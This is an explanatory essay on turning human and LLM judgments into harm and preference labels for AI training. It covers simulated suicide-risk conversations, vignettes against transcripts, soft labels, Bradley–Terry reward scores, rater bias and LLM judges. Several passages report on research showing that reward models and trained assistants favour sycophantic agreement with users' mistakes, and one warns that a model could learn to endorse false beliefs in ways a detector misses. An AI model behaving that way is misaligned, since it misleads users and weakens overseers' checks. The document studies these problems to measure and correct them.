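When real conversations are too sensitive to share, researchers can simulate them. This produces a transcript, but the case is still invented, as in a vignette. The mental health company Spring Health uses simulated conversations in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. One language model plays a user based on a profile written by clinicians, and the chatbot under test replies.

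*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports 75 early ratings of whole conversations by 15 clinicians, who often disagreed with one another. An LLM judge matched the clinicians only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on which aspect of the chatbot's behaviour they were rating, and tended to be more lenient.

The company then revised the scoring guide and trained its raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report that six clinicians rated 90 new conversations, three per conversation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. Experts evidently can judge transcripts consistently, even though the three experts who rated mental health replies in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* could not. But the six clinicians all worked for the company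 that wrote the scoring guide. Their agreement shows that they applied it consistently, not that chatbots with better scores prevent more suicides.

The remaining disagreements were often serious. When two clinicians gave different ratings, the most common combination (27.5% of cases) was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. Four LLM judges also missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' majority ratings in the most harmful category.

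The study also checked whether people judging a case could detect the details written into it. Each profile specified how suicidal the simulated user was and how openly they would talk about it. Clinicians who read the conversations identified the intended level of risk 72% of the time, and nearly always underestimated it when they were wrong. They identified the intended level of openness 37% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three levels.

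Comparing ratings by intended openness would therefore mostly measure the effect of an instruction that the simulated users failed to follow, and would reveal little about how openness affects people's judgments. Researchers should have people who don't know the instructions code each finished conversation for openness, and use those codes in the analysis.

The clinicians found the users' problems fairly realistic (3.4 out of 5 on average), but the way the users communicated less so (2.9). Some raters said the users repeated themselves. Simulation can preserve the order of events, which a short vignette loses, but the simulated user may not sound like someone in distress.

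### Testing vignettes against matching transcripts

None of these studies randomly assigned people to judge either a real transcript or a vignette describing the same conversation, so they don't show how much the format itself changes harm labels. A developer could measure this effect by running an experiment with that random assignment.

The developer would start with, say, 120 conversations that users had agreed to share, after removing anything that could identify the users. Two people would independently code each transcript on the dimensions of the vignette study, such as the topic, the stated purpose, the user's vulnerability and the type of reply. A writer who had not seen any harm ratings would use the codes to write a vignette for each conversation. The developer would then randomly assign each respondent to judge only transcripts or only vignettes, and ask both groups the same question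 about harm.

Suppose each respondent judges eight cases, and each case receives 11 ratings in each format. This would take 330 respondents, and the results might look like this:

| | Vignettes | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (0 to 100) | 52 | 41 |
| Effect of a teenage user | +12 | +5 |
| Reliability of a case's average rating | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Suppose also that the correlation between the two formats' average ratings of the cases is 0.60.

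The first row compares absolute levels. Vignettes receive harm ratings 11 points higher than transcripts of the same cases. If a developer used vignettes to choose a cut-off of 50, many conversations that should be blocked would get through, because readers would rate their transcripts below 50. The developer would have to set the cut-off using transcripts. If the sample included extra conversations of rare and dangerous kinds, the averages would also need weighting to describe ordinary use.

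The second row compares attribute effects. Vignette respondents react more than twice as strongly to the user's age, perhaps because the vignette states it outright. If the variances were like those in the earlier examples and half the cases involved teenagers, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlation compares rankings, meaning whether the cases that seem worst in one format also seem worst in the other. It looks mediocre, but both sets of averages contain noise. Correcting for this gives

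0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.80.

With enough ratings, the two formats would rank the cases quite similarly. The correction estimates what better data would show, but it doesn't improve the labels the developer already has. To estimate how strongly the existing vignette averages correlate with the stable opinion of transcript readers, the developer should correct only for noise in the transcript ratings, which gives 0.60 / √0.70, or about 0.72.

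The corrected figure is also uncertain. With 120 cases, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.47 to 0.70, which becomes 0.63 to 0.94 after correction, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. The reliabilities should come from comparing different groups of respondents who judged the same cases. If the developer instead measured how consistently the same people answered over time, the reliabilities would not reflect lasting disagreements between people. They would probably be too high, which would make the correction too small.

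To help explain any differences, a third group could read the transcripts with a short summary of the coded facts at the top. If the effect of the user being a teenager then rose from 5 points to about 12, readers of the plain transcripts had probably missed the clues to the user's age. If it stayed near 5, something else in the conversation, such as the user's evident knowledge of the subject, had probably made age matter less.

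Real conversations with teenagers also differ from those with adults in ways that nobody has coded, and these differences appear in the transcripts but not the vignettes. To isolate the effect of age, the developer could edit some transcripts, changing a remark about homework to one about work, and randomly assign respondents to the original or edited version.

Finally, the developer could ask the people who shared their conversations to rate those conversations at the time and again a few weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out. Some may regret following a reply that they, the vignette respondents and the transcript readers had all considered harmless.

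## Turning the judgments into training labels

Training requires a definite target for each case. When respondents disagree, the developer has to decide how to combine their answers, and two reasonable methods can produce opposite labels from the same ratings.

### Four targets from the same ten ratings

Suppose ten people rate the reply that explains how to locate a former partner's phone. Four give it 5, 10, 10 and 15 out of 100, and six give it 55, 55, 60, 60, 60 and 70. The cut-off is again 50.

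| Treatment | Target | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Harmful" | The side of the cut-off most people chose | The size of the majority and the strength of anyone's view |
| Mean score | 40 | Average severity | Whether people agreed |
| Full distribution | Four low ratings and six moderately high ones | The size and shape of the disagreement | Who gave which rating |
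| Prediction for each respondent | Ten separate ratings | Who disagreed | Nothing yet, but someone must still combine the predictions |

The majority label is "harmful", but the mean is below the cut-off, so a developer who averages the ratings first will label the reply "not harmful". Both calculations are correct, but the majority label counts everyone equally, while the mean gives more influence to people with extreme ratings. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine individual opinions into a group decision.

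A *soft label* keeps part of the distribution. Here it would be 0.6, the share of ratings above 50. Engineers usually train a classifier to output a probability *p* that minimises

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

where *q* is the target. The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With the majority label, *q* is 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty about a case on which four people in ten disagreed. With the soft label it learns 0.6. Entering the ten yes/no answers as separate training examples has the same effect, because their average loss is this formula with *q* at 0.6.

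In practice the gains can be small. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three of these treatments on a hate-speech dataset. On posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, a model trained on soft labels scored 0.605 and one trained on majority labels scored 0.595, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third model had a separate output for each annotator and averaged those outputs into one prediction, which can hide the minority views it had learned. It did worst on disputed posts. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels and individual annotations had more effect on which comments the predictions got right than on how closely the predictions matched the annotators overall.

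Predicting individuals' judgments also takes many ratings from each person. The personalised predictions in *PluriHarms* used 100 ratings per respondent, while respondents in the 144-vignette design supply only eight each. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which did better than both majority labels and individual models. This method would be hard to apply to the 144-vignette design because respondents with different decks have no cases in common to compare.

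### From choices to reward scores

Engineers convert preference pairs into scores with the formula introduced earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Solving it for the gap between the scores gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where *P* is the probability that a respondent prefers A to B.

Suppose 80% of respondents prefer an explained refusal (A) to general information (B), and 70% prefer general information to full instructions (C). The score gaps, in log-odds, are 1.39 and 0.85. Adding them puts A about 2.2 above C, so the model predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C, even though nobody compared the two. A reward model fitted to such choices can also score replies that no respondent has seen.

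Converting pairwise choices into scores can misrepresent people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Pairwise choices also can't reveal that a population is divided. If half of respondents nearly always choose A and the other half nearly always choose B, the estimated difference between the scores of A and B is zero, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent. According to a proof the paper cites, separating such groups requires rankings of at least three replies.

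A score can also turn a modest majority into a fixed rule. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 289 people to choose between every pair of eight invented kidney patients and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that an algorithm using one pooled set of scores will always save the higher-scoring patient. If 60% of people would choose that patient, the other 40% have no influence on the outcome.

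### Random errors and shared ones

Random errors shrink the gap between scores. Suppose the true preference for A is 80%, but respondents flip 14% of their answers at random, about the rate for contested pairs in the kidney studies. The observed share is then

0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716,

and the estimated gap falls from 1.39 to 0.92. More comparisons would only measure 0.92 more precisely. But A still scores higher than B, and would do so as long as people flipped fewer than half their answers. If repeated items show that the flip rate is *f*, the developer can recover the true share:

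(observed share − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.716 − 0.14) / 0.72 = 0.80.

The correction fails if the flip rate varies between pairs. People seldom flip on obvious cases, so the observed preference for a clearly better reply might be 98%. Correcting that with a 14% flip rate gives an impossible 117%. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a training method with more realistic noise, which affects close calls more than clear ones. Developers should estimate separate flip rates for easy and difficult pairs.

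Some randomness does no such damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. Training still followed the same overall trend, though the paper suggests it may need more comparisons for the noise to average out. The formula already allows for this variation, but not for the additional 14% of random flips.

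As with ratings, a framing bias that favours one of the two replies does not average out. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the question's wording leads 53% of respondents to choose the warmer one. The warmer reply will then score 0.12 higher than the other. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that gap is 0.20, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.02, and the bias looks like a well-established preference.

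*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same shift, from 50% to 53%, to show how training can enlarge a bias. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, a shift of Δr in the score gap between two replies multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ) in the ideal case. The shift from 50% to 53% corresponds to a Δr of about 0.12, which makes those odds 3.3 times as high when λ is 0.1. The paper's hypothesis is that distressing work makes raters favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. It has no direct evidence of this, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

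*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides experimental evidence that a question's wording can affect the reward learned from the answers. Changing only the question changed respondents' preferences, and when the question matched the learning method's assumptions, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often. A developer can therefore use wording to improve the data, but must first decide what the preferences should measure.

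If raters share a preference for flattery, it can spread to the reward model and then to the assistant's replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under idealised conditions, with unlimited data, a reward model will reproduce raters' average bias towards agreeing with the user. They also used public reward models to score 128 replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user was mistaken. Half the replies endorsed the mistake and half corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

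This experiment doesn't prove that raters caused every bias in the reward models. A reward model may fail to recognise the correct answer, and reward models can depart from human opinion in other ways, as their low scores for partial compliance suggested. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when a reply endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such replies. Otherwise, the model being trained may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

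### Scoring real transcripts from attribute effects

A developer can avoid labelling whole conversations by using the vignettes to estimate what each detail contributes. People or an LLM then code real transcripts on the same dimensions, and a formula adds up the effects. Suppose the vignette study produced these:

| Detail | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score: adult, no stated purpose, general information about locating a phone | 15 |
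| Harmful purpose | +25 |
| Teenage user | +10 |
| Full instructions | +20 |

A transcript in which an adult with a harmful purpose gets full instructions would score 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, above the cut-off. Anyone can see how the points add up, and a developer who thinks age should count for more can change one number instead of collecting new labels.

In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built a similar system for AI prompts. A language model lists who might be affected if an assistant complied, what harms and benefits might follow, and how likely, serious and immediate each one is. A formula with 28 weights combines these estimates into a harm score. The researchers fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts that already had labels, rather than to a vignette study. The system averaged 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the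 other moderation systems they tested scored below 0.72.

It did much worse on the borderline prompts in *PluriHarms*. Even with weights fitted to each respondent, its predictions were off by an average of 31 points out of 100, compared with about 20 for GPT-4.1 given examples of the same person's ratings. An interpretable formula that separates plainly harmful requests from harmless ones can still predict people's judgments poorly on requests they disagree about.

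Adding up effects fails when they interact, as purpose and age did in the earlier fractional-design example. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) searched 15 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare for patterns that a simple sum would miss. Their simple model gave each kind of character a fixed value, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. A neural network predicted choices less well than this model when trained on small samples but better when trained on large ones, so the simple model had missed systematic patterns. Adding features for how the two groups differed, such as in age, closed much of the gap between the models.

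A study with 4,320 ratings is probably too small for a neural network to find interactions between factors, so the developer should choose a few likely ones in advance. In the 144-vignette design, for example, each of the nine combinations of purpose and vulnerability has 480 ratings, so the standard error of its average is about 1 point.

Real transcripts also contain things that no vignette included, such as a request about forging prescriptions or an assistant that refuses twice and then gives in. The formula has no number for these, and using the number for the nearest level is a guess. Freedman and colleagues avoided a similar guess by using their scores only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to the same number of patients. Their survey asked who should get a single kidney, so it provided no evidence about whether one favoured patient should come before two others. Transcript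 coders should have a "none of these" option, and people should judge the conversations marked that way.

Coding errors produce wrong labels even if the vignette study measured every effect perfectly. If a coder misses the harmful purpose in the example, the score falls from 60 to 35 and the reply passes. When a detail is rare, most reports of it can be false. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations have a harmful purpose, and a coder detects 60% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The coder will flag 120 real cases and 294 false ones, so 71% of the conversations that receive the extra 25 points shouldn't have them. This problem doesn't show up in vignette studies because the researchers always know which level they wrote.

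### Labels from language models

Many developers now have language models supply the labels. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on 47,062 synthetic assistant replies. LLM judges checked each reply three times for each of eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the assistant as a substitute for human relationships. Taking the majority judgment for each behaviour produced 373,873 labels.

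One person checked 2,959 of these labels and agreed with 92.4% of them, ranging from 83.1% to 98.9% depending on the behaviour. With only one annotator, it is impossible to tell whether the remaining disagreements were mistakes by the LLM judge or cases on which people would also disagree. In the best version of the system, a classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies and an LLM judge confirms them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the instances it flagged were correct, and it found 76% of those present.

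The synthetic replies have the same gaps in coverage as vignettes. The researchers excluded prompts that asked for role-play, which is common in conversations with companion chatbots. In real conversations from the companion app Replika, the LLM judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77.1% contained narrated actions between asterisks, so the judge may have mistaken fiction for literal claims.

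The system labels behaviours but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. In vignette studies, people could judge how harmful it is when an assistant tells a lonely teenager that it has emotions, while LLM judges could find the conversations where this happens.

LLM judges are much more consistent than people when they repeat a task, but the task's design still affects their judgments. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' study of layouts. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each of twelve versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

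| Comparison | Median agreement (kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Same model and task, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different version of the task | 0.76 |
| Model and human majority | 0.54 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and version. Some of the models were small or old, which widens that range, but the same model's labels also changed with the version. Without the confidence question, the standard deviation of the share across versions was 5.1 percentage points for the LLMs, compared with 2.7 across the five layouts that people used. This comparison is rough because the versions weren't identical.

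Testing a layout on people doesn't show how it will affect a model. Reiter and colleagues found that asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that LLMs called offensive by 2.7 points. They did not train classifiers on the labels, so some of these differences might average out in training. Changing the judge can also change the labels. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of LLM annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the items in a standard dataset.

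### Real users and simulated ones

Preference data from people's own conversations avoids the artificial cases of vignettes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this data improves an assistant and whether training should be personalized to each user. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four assistants without knowing which was which, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100.

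| Assistant | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's preferences, with settings for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model (mostly Llama 3.1 8B) | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from pooled preferences, and personal settings added only about 1.5 points. The result supports combining people's preferences when the aim is a model that most of them like. It is weaker evidence for combining judgments about harm, on which a group may be firmly split. The pooled model may also have provided some personalisation for people who return to the same topics, since it could learn what users with similar questions preferred.

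The bias towards flattery persisted in real conversations. An LLM scored the two trained assistants half a point more sycophantic than the other two on a ten-point scale. Users' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, even after the researchers accounted for length and other traits. Users were also inconsistent when they both rated and ranked the same four conversations, choosing the same favourite both ways only 68.8% of the time.

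Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did. But they identified an individual person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Showing them the person's actual conversations raised this to 40.1%.

The order in which assistants appeared affected simulated users' rankings far more than people's. In their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first assistant best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people ranked the assistant in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users also preferred generic policy debates to subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The simulations used an older model and simple role descriptions,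 so newer simulators may do better. But a developer who replaces vignette respondents with simulated ones loses the human judgments and is still relying on invented cases.

### Checks before release

Before using the labels, the developer should test them on real transcripts that weren't used to build them. A random split isn't strict enough if near-copies end up on both sides. To avoid this, Akpinar and colleagues kept all replies to the same test case on the same side of the split. Keeping at least one whole topic out of training would also show how the classifier handles new topics.

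Suppose the developer sets aside 400 transcripts and has a panel of respondents give each one a majority label. The results of the checks might look like this:

| What the developer compares with the panel's labels | Labels that change |
|---|---|
| The same panel, same question, two weeks later | 9% |
| A new panel, same question | 13% |
| A new panel, second wording | 21% |
| The trained classifier | 24% |

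Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points or less. The 21% overstates the effect of the wording, because a new panel would have changed 13% of the labels anyway. That 13% is also the baseline for the classifier's 24%.

The developer should also report the direction of the changes. The second wording changed 84 labels. If 70 of them became "harmful" and 14 became "not harmful", the second wording is stricter and raises the share of replies labeled harmful by 14 points. If 42 changed each way, that share stays the same, and adjusting the cut-off would not help.

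A changed label doesn't always change what the classifier learns, as Kern and colleagues found with their models. The developer should therefore train a second classifier on labels from the other wording and count how many of the 400 transcripts the two classifiers classify differently. If an LLM judge supplies the labels, the developer should run the same test with at least two versions of the task for every model under consideration.

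Deleting every label that changes with the wording would leave mostly easy cases, a fault that *PluriHarms* finds in existing safety datasets. Averaging the judgments from both wordings into soft labels would keep the difficult cases. For the most dangerous requests, the developer could instead label a reply harmful if it is judged harmful under either wording, and accept some unnecessary refusals.
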